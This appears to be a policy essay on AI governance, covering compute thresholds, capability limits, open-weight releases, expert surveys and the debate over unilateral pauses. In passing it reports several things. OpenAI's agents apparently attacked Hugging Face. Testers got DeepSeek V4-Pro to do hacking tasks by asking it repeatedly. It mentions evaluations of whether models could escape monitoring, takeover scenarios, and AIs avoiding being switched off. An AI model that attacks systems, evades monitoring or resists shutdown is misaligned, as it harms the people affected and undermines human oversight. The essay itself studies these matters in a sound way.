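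Vladimir Nesov, a frequent commentator on the subject, replied that Kaplan was writing about most Claude models, not all. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's strongest models, took about 3 × 10^26 operations to train. If newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26, and a more dangerous model would take more. This is a fair defence of limiting the largest training runs now, but it gives governments only a little more time, because if efficiency improves sixfold a year, the 10^26 operations in Nesov's example would fall to 1.7 × 10^25 within a year.

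### Would a falling threshold work?

Regulators could lower the threshold as algorithms improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts meet regularly to revise it, lowering it whenever a developer matches an earlier model's performance with less compute. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission change its threshold without a new law.

A lower threshold would apply to more and more developers as training becomes cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the computing power a dollar can buy grows by about 1.3 times a year. If algorithms also become six times as efficient each year, the cost of training an equally capable model would fall almost eightfold annually. A model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $13 million after one year and $1.6 million after two. By then a regulator would be monitoring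 universities and small start-ups as well as a handful of large companies.

In October 2026, the investor David Sacks objected to a draft federal bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat any model above 10^25 operations as a frontier model, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), and Sacks expects it to cover most of Silicon Valley eventually. But raising the threshold to spare start-ups would also exempt much of what the leading companies build, since even 10^26 is too high to include most recent Claude models.

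The burden of a computing threshold depends on what happens to developers who exceed it. A start-up can fill in a short report, but it may not survive a ban or a year of inspections. Regulators could therefore keep lowering a reporting threshold for quite a long time. They could probably keep lowering a cap for only a few years before enforcing it meant monitoring a very large number of people. A cap would be even less useful once a developer had published a dangerous model's weights, because others could run or adapt the model without training one from scratch.

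### Would it be better to measure capability?

Officials could instead base a limit on what a model can do, however efficiently the developer trained it. OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better), moves toward this. OpenAI's own measurements show why limiting compute may not be enough. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that log-perplexity in OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. Someone who looked only at the size of training runs could have missed much of this change.

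But perplexity measures a model after pretraining, and developers then improve it through reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. Radar Digital gives two examples from Kaplan. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3 but scored lower on the index, 137 to 149. Kaplan also warns that limiting only pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment risks.

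A company could also manipulate the score. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, because it assigns zero probability to some of the text it has to predict. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on perplexity would be better than nothing if an independent body judged compliance.

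Anthropic proposes that outside evaluators test a finished model's abilities, check whether it could escape monitoring, and assess how much of the work on new models AI was doing itself. These measures are closer to what people fear than a count of operations is. But they require tests that officials can trust, and compute limits were attractive because they avoided that need. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), models had begun to exceed what even METR's tests could measure by early 2026. A developer also has to train a model before anyone can test it, so a capability limit is better at stopping the release of a dangerous model than at preventing its creation.

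### Limiting the compute for research

If better algorithms weaken a cap, governments could try to slow the research that produces them. Larsen and colleagues argue that a limit on models alone lets companies keep making discoveries they can't yet use. If the limit ended or a company broke it, someone could apply all those discoveries at once, and thieves could steal them in the meantime.

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so limits on compute could help here too. Kaplan thinks compute may still matter more to AI research than any other resource. A government could restrict the share of chips that companies use to make AI more capable while leaving them free to serve their customers, which is close to what Lifland prefers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers a starting point, because the company now publishes figures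 on how it divides its compute and how much of its research is done by AI. A bill that State Senator Josh Becker introduced in California in December 2026 would make such reports compulsory. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, large developers would have to publish them every month, subject to independent checks, and the bill would cap the compute they use to build more capable systems.

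Limiting the computing power used for capability research is the most direct answer to the efficiency problem, but it is less simple than counting chips. The same chip can answer customers' questions and test new algorithms, and a company might describe research that makes models more capable as safety work. Inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing, which probably means working inside the company. Larsen and colleagues add that a company could quickly move its chips back to capability research if the limit ended.

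A national limit on research would not stop discoveries elsewhere. If China did not adopt a similar limit, its researchers could keep making better use of the chips they had, and the American lead would shrink. Supporters of a halt would see this as a reason to negotiate with China, while people who want to protect the lead could see it as a reason to reject the limit and tighten export controls.

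## Whether model weights should be published

Publishing a model's weights can undermine limits on compute and most other remedies, since running a published model takes far less compute than training one. Some people who fear AI still want developers to publish weights, because they are at least as afraid of what a few companies or governments might do with AI that nobody else has.

### What changes when weights are public

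Customers use a closed model by sending requests to the developer's computers, so the developer can watch for misuse, ban a user, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model. When a developer publishes the weights, people can copy the model to their own machines, where the developer can do none of these things.

*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open weights from open source, which also includes the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of its training data. Outsiders can run and alter these models but could not easily rebuild them.

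The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the benefits of publishing weights in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). A hospital, for example, could run an open model without sending patients' records to anyone, and the developer could not change or discontinue the hospital's copy. Researchers can also study the weights directly, which some of AISI's own safety work requires.

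The same access lets people remove safeguards. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but someone who has the weights can often reverse that training easily. CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal published at West Point, reports that models altered in this way had almost no guardrails left. AISI's testers got DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, to carry out hacking tasks without altering it. It occasionally refused, but complied after they asked again a few times.

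### The case for restriction

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, while a company that keeps them private can still publish them later. This matters because testers do not know everything a new model can do. In early December 2026, US agencies and eight technology companies urged a rapid move to new forms of encryption after advances in cryptography. Mowshowitz warned in *AI #197* (2026) that AI would gain other abilities nobody had considered, and that some could have terrifying consequences if closed American models did not have a large lead. If a closed model has such an ability, its developer can at least restrict access while others prepare.

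Publishing a model's weights also makes the model available to attackers. In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei doubts that broad access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology, where a capable enough model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while producing and distributing a defence would take years even if everything went well. Attackers have less of an advantage in computer security, because a software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days of learning about it.

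Other remedies depend on an identifiable developer to restrain. A regulator can order one company to withdraw a model, but it cannot find and delete thousands of private copies. A treaty inspector would have the same difficulty.

Amodei nevertheless opposes a ban on open weights. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. When some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open models, he pointed out that the people likely to misuse AI are mostly not legitimate American businesses. Washington debated a ban but decided against it, according to Mozilla. Amodei would instead require every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to pass tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks before release. He accepts that this would work only if China took part.

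Applying the same test to all models would affect open and closed ones differently. A closed model might pass because its developer monitors users and blocks dangerous answers. An equally capable open model might fail because testers would have to assume that attackers could remove those protections. Technology writer Mike Masnick's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) goes further, accusing Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good.

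The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests judging an open model by its *marginal risk*, meaning how much its release adds to the danger from models and other technologies people already have. If attackers can already download something just as useful, publishing another model does little harm. This test works for a single decision but can mislead over a series of them, because each release becomes the baseline for the next. Developers could make ten releases that each add a little risk and reach a total that nobody would have accepted in a single release.

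### The case for openness

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is more worried about who will control AI. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), a reply to Scott Alexander, he objects to plans in which a few supposedly careful companies race ahead and then make decisions for everyone else. He does not dismiss the danger of AI, and according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he considers public resignation a reasonable choice for employees who think their company's work is too dangerous. But he fears that most countries will depend on a few foreign companies and have no enforceable claim to a share of the wealth those companies create.

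This makes Buterin sympathetic to open-weight developers in China and elsewhere. American critics call some of these developers "distillation attackers" because they train their models on the answers of stronger closed models, but Buterin has trouble taking that label seriously. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports his view that published weights reduce the advantage of closed companies and give more people access to defensive tools.

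Since 2023 Buterin has promoted an idea he calls *d/acc*, in which the "d" stands mainly for "defensive" and "decentralised" and "acc" for "acceleration". He wants people to speed up work on technologies that make defence easier, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and secure software. He has compared this to geography, saying that island powers, which are hard to invade, have tended to be freer and more open than powers on the steppe, where attacking is easy. If everyone can defend themselves easily, society has less need of a central authority that watches everybody.

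Unlike a vaccine, a general-purpose AI model can help attackers as well as defenders. A hospital could use it to find holes in its software, but so could criminals who want to break in. Buterin's d/acc therefore supports publishing a model only where defenders would gain more from it than attackers. Someone who accepts d/acc could favour open tools for computer security but oppose an open model with advanced skills in virology.

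Companies make a similar argument about defence. In July 2026 more than 200 organisations, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta, signed an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. They concede that a developer cannot control weights after release, and that others can make modified versions that are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. OpenAI and Google signed a few days after the letter appeared, but Anthropic did not sign, according to Masnick.

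The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents offers some support for publishing weights. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations points out that Hugging Face used a Chinese AI model to work out what had happened. A victim may well want a tool that does not belong to the company whose AI attacked it.

Both sides have commercial motives. Many signatories sell chips, cloud services or products that become more valuable when good models are free. On the other side, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that developers of closed models would benefit from tighter scrutiny of open ones. Critics such as David Sacks say such scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture.

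Outside researchers may not need published weights, because a company could give them private access. But the company would choose its own critics, and it could end their access if it disliked their findings. An independent body could choose the researchers instead. That would serve safety research well, but it would not help a country that wanted its own AI system.

Publishing weights does not spread power evenly. Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill 1,400 gigabytes if stored at four bits each. That is slightly more than the combined memory of 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Universities, businesses and small countries could afford this hardware. Most individuals would have to pay someone else to run the model, though publication would give them many more providers to choose from.

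### How far behind are open models?

A developer that withholds a model gains little time if someone else soon publishes an equally good one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open models take to reach scores that closed models reached earlier. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Mozilla reported in September that open models were about four months behind on two measures.

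In the summer of 2026, AISI tested models' hacking ability on 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each, and in simulated attacks on whole computer networks. One simulation had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, the best open model at the time, GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four months earlier, and on the 32-step simulation it matched those released nearly seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, later found that Kimi K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2.

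Open models can also be far cheaper to use. On tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. The lower price helps both a small charity checking its software and a criminal attacking many targets at once.

AISI regards the gap as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get something similar without safeguards. Three or four months may be enough to repair the most important software, though many organisations install updates slowly. That is far too little time to build the biological defences Amodei has in mind. If AI research speeds up, models released three months apart will differ more in what they can do, so each month of delay will matter more to both defenders and attackers.

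Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open models, so American rules alone cannot determine how much is published. In October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. Chinese developers could probably keep publishing under these rules, but their government would gain a way to stop a release it considered too valuable or too dangerous.

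### What the Kimi result supports

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, tried a compromise with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched in October 2026. During training, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) explains that the company traced this skill to security material in the training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both but kept the general coding tasks, then published the weights in November.

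Moonshot compared the released model with a version trained without these cuts. Each task supplied a program's source code, a short hint and the working program, which could be part of the Linux operating system. To succeed, the model had to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing within three attempts. The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, scored 33.3%, and a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

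Filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But without filtering, the score would have risen by 57 points from one model to the next, and filtering reduced that gain by only about a sixth. An attacker who can move on to another flaw may hardly notice the difference.

The result shows that a developer can weaken a dangerous skill while keeping a model very good at ordinary coding, but it does not show that filtering makes a model safe to publish. Stricter filtering might do better. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on the same base as K3, so it did not test removing the material from the start. Someone with the weights might also be able to teach the model the missing skills again. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists training that resists such tampering as an unsolved problem. Filtering also works only for dangers the developer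 has thought of.

Moonshot's timing may have protected people more than its filtering did. The company says that open models should not advance what AI can do in hacking, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This gives defenders a head start, but the rule doesn't limit how dangerous an open model can eventually be. Applied to biology, it would let a developer publish a model that could design a pandemic virus once closed models had been able to do so for three months.

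A more cautious option is staged access. A developer might first offer the model only through its own computers, then give the weights to selected researchers, and publish them only if nothing alarming happened. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) treats OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 as the standard example of using time as a policy tool. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that developers and defenders watch how people use a model at each stage. But watching ordinary users of a hosted model cannot show what criminals would do after removing its safeguards, so the selected researchers would have to try removing them before publication. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) adds that if a developer cannot release a model safely, it must not release it at all.

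### Why it is hard to split the difference

People who want a halt would usually prefer a slowdown to nothing, and people who want licences can accept disclosure as a start. A compromise over weights is harder, because reducing the danger one side fears can increase the danger the other side fears. If a company waits six months before publishing a model, it keeps the model from criminals during that time but also has sole use of it. The more dangerous a model is, the more power it is likely to give whoever keeps it. The models Amodei would be most reluctant to see published are therefore the ones Buterin would least want a small group to own.

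Publishing model weights and restricting them could both be permanent mistakes. Restriction seems cautious because a company can publish later, but a company or government that had used its AI to gain lasting power over everyone else would have little reason to publish, and perhaps nobody could force it to.

Amodei fears concentrated power too, but mainly in the hands of authoritarian governments. He thinks open weights hardly affect that danger, because such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret. He favors export controls to keep the United States ahead. People who live in neither the United States nor a rival authoritarian country may see an American lead as concentrated power too.

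Few people on either side of the debate object to publishing models too weak to cause serious harm, so the dispute concerns only the most capable ones. For those, Buterin has suggested a "transparent sandbox", which would physically divide a model's weights among several countries. This could prevent any single organisation from controlling the model or tampering with it in private, but the countries would have to agree on what the model was allowed to do, and rivals might find that almost as hard as agreeing to a treaty.

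Supporters of a halt can argue that it avoids both dangers more simply, because no one can publish or monopolise a model that was never built. But someone who mainly fears concentrated power might also distrust the treaty's enforcers.

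## What divides people who accept the danger

People who are equally afraid of AI favor different remedies largely because they hold different beliefs about alignment, rivals and power. Someone who thinks alignment will take decades sees little use in a 60-day wait, and someone who thinks China would cheat sees little use in a treaty. After Scott Alexander published an essay on 31 October 2026, differences in the same beliefs led to a dispute about whether a careful company should stop building AI even if its rivals carry on.

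### Five beliefs and the remedies they favour

The arguments for the main remedies depend on different answers to five questions:

| Question | An answer that favours building carefully or keeping a lead | An answer that favours something else |
|---|---|---|
| How hard is alignment? | Careful developers can probably manage it | Present methods will fail, so nobody should build superintelligence yet |
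| How much time does it need? | A year or two, which one country could afford | Many years, which would require a deal with China |
| Would rivals honour a deal? | No, so the United States should stay ahead | Yes, if inspectors can check, so governments should negotiate |
| Who should have power over AI? | A responsible company or a democratic government | No small group, so developers should publish weights |
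| Does work on one remedy harm another? | Yes, and campaigns against careful companies do harm | No, so people can support several remedies at once |

Carlsmith names three abilities that make AI development safer: developing new capabilities safely (*safety progress*), measuring and forecasting the danger (*risk evaluation*), and holding development back when safety requires it (*capability restraint*). People who expect rapid safety progress can put their hopes in careful companies. Licensing depends heavily on risk evaluation, and a treaty is a form of capability restraint.

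Even people who know the arguments well disagree about how hard alignment is. A participant in the discussion of *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a 2025 post about strategy, listed the points on which they differ. One is whether developers can train an AI to accept correction, at least below the highest capability levels. Another is whether AI will improve so suddenly that the next training run could be the last. A third is whether a powerful AI would be even slightly kind to humans, which might be enough for it to leave them the solar system. The participant was no more than about 75% confident of any of the pessimistic answers.

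The answers also affect one another. The same participant pointed out that people who find alignment fairly easy have to worry more about misuse, because an AI that reliably does what its owner wants is more useful to an owner with bad intentions. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible has less reason to care who builds superintelligence first. One contributor to the discussion of Max Tegmark's *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* was pessimistic about everything, believing that people could neither stop AI nor control it and having only a small hope that cooperation would improve.

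Doubts about cooperation are common. The AI researcher David Krueger, interviewed for a study described below, called the failure to solve global coordination problems "the fundamental underlying issue". He compared AI to climate change, on which scientists had agreed for 40 or 50 years without effective joint action. A contributor to the discussion of Tegmark's post was more hopeful, because China banned for-profit tutoring in 2021 and the industry shrank by about 80%, even though families were competing fiercely to educate their children. The ban is evidence that a determined government can end a race at home, but much weaker evidence that two governments would keep a promise to each other.

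Distrust of power can be a reason to oppose a halt as well as a reason to oppose companies. In *Alignment to Evil*, the blogger tetraspace expects governments to set up any shutdown and therefore to control how it ends. Governments might use the extra time for a project to solve alignment, but authoritarians could take over the project and use its success to create a dystopia.

People who accept the danger also disagree about how risky it is to involve the public. A treaty needs a lot of public support, whereas a safety researcher can influence a company quietly. Grace complains that some people in AI safety see the public as "a kind of wild and crazy god one could awaken". She thinks involving the public is not very dangerous, so she has less reason than they do to prefer quiet work inside companies.

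### What the expert studies measured

None of the four main studies of expert opinion shows which beliefs lead people to favor which remedies. One included experts' views on what to do, but it was small and is now old. The others mostly measured views of the danger.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), a report for the research organisation FAR AI, covers 17 interviews that McLean held with AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. He chose people with varied opinions and backgrounds, though partly by whom he could reach, and all of them took the risk of existential catastrophe at least somewhat seriously. Nobody from MIRI was available, so the sample lacks the best-known supporters of a halt.

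Seven of the 17 accepted some version of the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly disagreed with it. Four thought that AI would probably leap to superintelligence soon after it could do AI research, and one thought this unlikely. McLean warns that the rest did not necessarily disagree, because not every subject came up in every interview.

When the interviewer asked how people might prevent a disaster, the interviewees mostly mentioned technical solutions, a safety mindset among researchers, sensible regulation and a basic science of AI. He also asked what mistakes the AI safety movement had made. Some blamed it for encouraging a race by supporting the leading companies, and others for campaigning for an unhelpful pause. So supporters of a halt and supporters of careful companies were already accusing each other of making things worse. Adam Gleave, one of the interviewees,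 called it "an open question" whether a reasonably careful company would be enough to prevent a takeover.

Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* They fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent people may be unable to control. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AIs with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. These findings help explain why some experts worry more than others, but not why the worried ones disagree about remedies.

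For *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break down the arguments guests had made about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and 2026. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. They then compared each optimist's reasoning with each pessimist's, even if the two had never met, and found 7,526 pairs whose conclusions could not both be true.

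For each pair, the models looked for *root disagreements*, those that would remain if the two people settled all their others. Koçak and colleagues compared how often each type occurred with how often it would occur if people disagreed about every part of their arguments equally:

| What the disagreement was about | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects | 40.1% | 28.6% |
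| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure. If most disagreements are about causes and forecasts like these, evidence could in principle narrow them. However, Koçak and colleagues mention an earlier project in which opposing experts, who also disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts, talked for months and hardly came closer to agreement.

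These results concern the danger itself, which many of the optimists do not accept. The study's example about jobs is closer to a disagreement over remedies. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but Dalio wants a serious plan for the losses, while Altman thinks the change will turn out well. Two of their four root disagreements are about cause and effect, such as whether the job losses will correct themselves. The other two are about values, including whether a change that is good on average still calls for urgent action to help the people it hurts. This is only one pair of speakers, but it suggests that values may matter more once people agree that a harm is coming.

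The largest of the four studies, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. They rated 24 risks anonymously, read one another's reasons and could change their answers, a procedure known as the Delphi method. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments took no new precautions. A catastrophe meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

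The experts then imagined that governments and organisations made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The estimated chance of catastrophe fell from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous AI capabilities, from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, and from 17% to 9% for misaligned AI. Saeri and colleagues deliberately did not say what the efforts were, and they accept that different experts may have imagined different policies. The experts therefore agreed that some remedy would help, but they did not have to agree on which one. They also gave AI developers and governments most of the responsibility for acting, which leaves open whether governments should license AI or ban it.

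The study shows that both fears behind the dispute over open weights are widespread. The experts estimated that, without new precautions, there is an 18% chance of a catastrophe from concentrated power and a 21% chance of one from weapons and cyberattacks, with heavily overlapping uncertainty ranges. Each expert also named three main concerns, and 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks while 23.5% included concentrated power.

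### Two camps or two plans?

Tegmark divides the AI safety community into two camps. People in Camp A think superintelligence is inevitable, perhaps because of capitalism or China, so they want their own company or country to build it first and do it safely. People in Camp B think racing is wrong because nobody could control the result, or because it would lead to tyranny or extinction. According to Tegmark, Camp A usually prefers voluntary commitments, while Camp B wants binding standards like those for medicines.

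That link between camps and policies looked weaker a year later. By November 2026 Dario Amodei wanted a government agency with the power to block models, though he still rejected a pause. He shared Camp A's main belief but supported Camp B's kind of law. Within Camp B, some members never want anyone to build superintelligence, while others would allow it once it was safe. Several people in the discussion of *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* thought the two groups could settle this later, since they want the same thing for now.

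Other participants objected to naming camps at all, because people who identify with a side may stop listening. One of them blamed polarisation for Americans' growing doubts about climate change even as the evidence for it grew stronger. Another participant replied that most countries have avoided this and have struggled with climate change for other reasons. A supporter of Tegmark's division argued that talk of a single safety community hides a basic conflict between members who are trying to prevent superintelligence and those who are trying to build it.

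*Plan 1 and Plan 2* describes two projects instead of camps. Plan 1 is to stop the race by international agreement and build a safe superintelligence later. Plan 2 is to make superintelligence go well even if the race continues. Someone who works on Plan 2 because it seems more realistic can still hope that Plan 1 succeeds. Its author, who is pessimistic about alignment, thinks that Plan 2 gets far more money, and that even donors who consider Plan 2 more likely to work may therefore do more good by giving an extra dollar to Plan 1.

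The reasoning about money is sound if extra spending does less good as a plan grows, but it assumes that Plan 1 can use the money and that neither plan harms the other. The author concedes that some people prefer Plan 2 for a worse reason: they want the status of building superintelligence and have persuaded themselves that they would do it most safely.

A participant in the discussion of Tegmark's post proposed a third group, people who are unsure which plan will work and want to fund both. Someone else called this group "fake", arguing that most people who claim to be in it end up supporting the race. The reply was that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had funded both technical research and efforts to reach international agreements.

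The plans are hardest to combine when they require the same company to do opposite things. One critic of *Plan 1 and Plan 2* argued that people who are not trying to stop the race will want the most safety-conscious company to go faster. A campaign that persuades that company to stop, or its best people to leave, therefore weakens Plan 2.

### Alexander's case against stopping alone

Alexander's essay *Against SURA* is about this conflict. SURA is his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". According to the definition quoted in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), SURA's supporters say that companies that take alignment seriously must stop, whatever their rivals do. They say that employees who take it seriously should resign, even if they work on safety or their company is better than its competitors, and that a country that takes it seriously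 should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if China does not.

Alexander uses "Plan A" for any attempt to get a global pause, including the scenario of that name that he helped write, and "Plan C" for everything else. In Buterin's summary of Plan C, the careful companies first race to extend their lead. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree to pause among themselves and put all their effort into making one AI safe. They release it at the last moment before a less careful company catches up.

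Alexander considers Plan A the best outcome, but he thinks it will probably fail and that much of humanity's chance of survival therefore depends on Plan C. That plan needs companies full of people who worry about alignment. If those people resign and their companies stop, the race goes on without them. He thinks campaigners for SURA are making Plan C much less likely to work in return for a slightly better chance of a pause, and he suspects they are not improving even that.

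Alexander thinks SURA makes sense only if some combination of four things is true: alignment is close to hopeless, at least under Plan C; racing to superintelligence under present conditions is simply wrong; racing uses up valuable time; and resignations help bring about a pause. Mowshowitz answers that other reasons could justify stopping, so SURA might be right even if all four were false. He agrees that people should prepare for the failure of a global pause, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks it applies to the world as a whole, and that an individual who works only on a pause may be doing the right thing if plenty of others are working on Plan C.

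The economics blogger Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, takes Alexander's side. He argues that monitoring a model closely during training costs money and waiting when something looks risky takes time, so a company can do both only if it has a lead and some market power. He says that if the leaders paused, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. He also believes there is no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least three years, so part of his disagreement with supporters of SURA is about the danger itself. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent of the sponsorship.

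### When would a campaign to stop alone help?

Some simple arithmetic shows which beliefs matter most here. Let *a* be the chance of a global halt, *A* the chance that humanity survives if there is one, and *C* the chance that it survives without one. The total chance of survival is:

aA + (1 − a)C

Suppose that a campaign for unilateral stops raises the chance of a halt by *d*, but lowers the chance of surviving without one by *e*, because it weakens the careful companies. The total becomes:

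(a + d)A + (1 − a − d)(C − e)

Subtracting the first total from the second shows that the campaign helps only if:

d(A − C) > (1 − a − d)e

The left side is the benefit of making a halt more likely, and the right side is the harm if no halt happens. The table uses invented numbers: a 10% chance of a halt, a 90% chance of surviving if a halt happens, and a campaign that raises the chance of a halt by two percentage points but lowers the chance of surviving without a halt by one percentage point.

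| Chance of survival without a halt (*C*) | Benefit | Harm | Change in the chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0080 | 0.0088 | −0.0008 |
| 46% | 0.0088 | 0.0088 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.0160 | 0.0088 | +0.0072 |

Two people could therefore agree about everything the campaign would do and still disagree about whether to join it, because one thinks alignment is harder than the other does. If one puts the chance of survival without a halt at 50%, her total estimate is 54%, and 45 of those 54 points come from cases in which no halt happens. Damage to Plan C would therefore lower her estimate a lot. If the other puts the chance of survival without a halt at 10%, his total is only 18%, and half of that depends on a halt.

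However, a small change in the estimate would reverse the optimist's answer. If the campaign made a halt 2.2 points more likely instead of 2, it would help her too, and nobody can estimate a campaign's effect that precisely. It is more useful to ask whether *d* and *e* are positive at all.

Mowshowitz doubts that *e* is positive. He accepts that extreme versions of SURA could damage Plan C, but he tentatively expects reasonable ones to help it on balance. For example, public resignations might frighten the remaining companies into adding safeguards. If *e* is zero, the campaign helps anyone who thinks a halt improves the chance of survival, however small *d* is. If *e* is negative, so that the campaign makes survival without a halt half a point more likely, even the person in the first row gains 0.0124. Alexander suspects that SURA makes a global pause less likely, which would make *d* negative.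 If he is right about that and about the damage to Plan C, the campaign does harm in both ways.

The effect also depends on who stops. A company may slow down slightly if it loses an engineer who makes models more capable, but losing its best alignment researcher may make it more dangerous without slowing it down at all. On this reasoning, Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining, could have been right to leave Anthropic, and Evan Hubinger, a safety lead, could have been right to stay. Under SURA, as Alexander defines it, both kinds of employee should leave.

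Counting only survival leaves out some of what people care about. Because wolajacy fears that a pause would become permanent, he or she values surviving through a halt much less than Alexander does. Buterin would value survival less if it meant living under a few powerful companies, and tetraspace would value it less if it meant living under the governments that ran the halt. These beliefs change the result just as a different chance of survival would.

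People who think it is simply wrong to build something that might kill everyone will reject the whole calculation. Mowshowitz does not generally judge actions by fixed duties, but he agrees that the race looks evil by that standard.

### A pause that ends if nobody follows

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks Alexander attacked a weak version of the idea. Irving proposes that a frontier company pause training on its own, but resume if the pause doesn't persuade others to join. It would announce that it had stopped all frontier training runs, and perhaps smaller experiments meant to make models more capable. Its staff would move to alignment research and products instead of losing their jobs.

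The company could define the pause to suit its own teams, without first negotiating a definition that suited everyone. It would offer to change the definition later so that other companies and countries could adopt it.

This keeps *e* small in the calculation, because the careful company keeps its researchers and loses only the time it spends waiting. It could even do some useful alignment work in that time. If nobody follows, it returns to the race a little further behind.

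Each company could instead promise to pause if the others do. That looks easier to agree to, because no company has to go first. Irving replies that it is not necessarily easier, because the promise commits a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and intend. Companies seldom act on such evidence, whereas any company can decide to stop its own training runs.

His proposal does not entirely avoid this problem, because the company must still judge whether its rivals have joined before it resumes. Rivals may also wait if they know the pause will end unless they join. The proposal works best if at least one rival wants to slow down but is afraid to go first. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a frontier company can stop training for a while, but their length did not depend on whether others joined.

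Lifland's preferred plan for the United States, to pause first and resume slowly if talks with China fail, has the same structure. A failed attempt would hurt the country more than it would hurt one company among several, because the American lead over China is short.

### Should every careful company reason this way?

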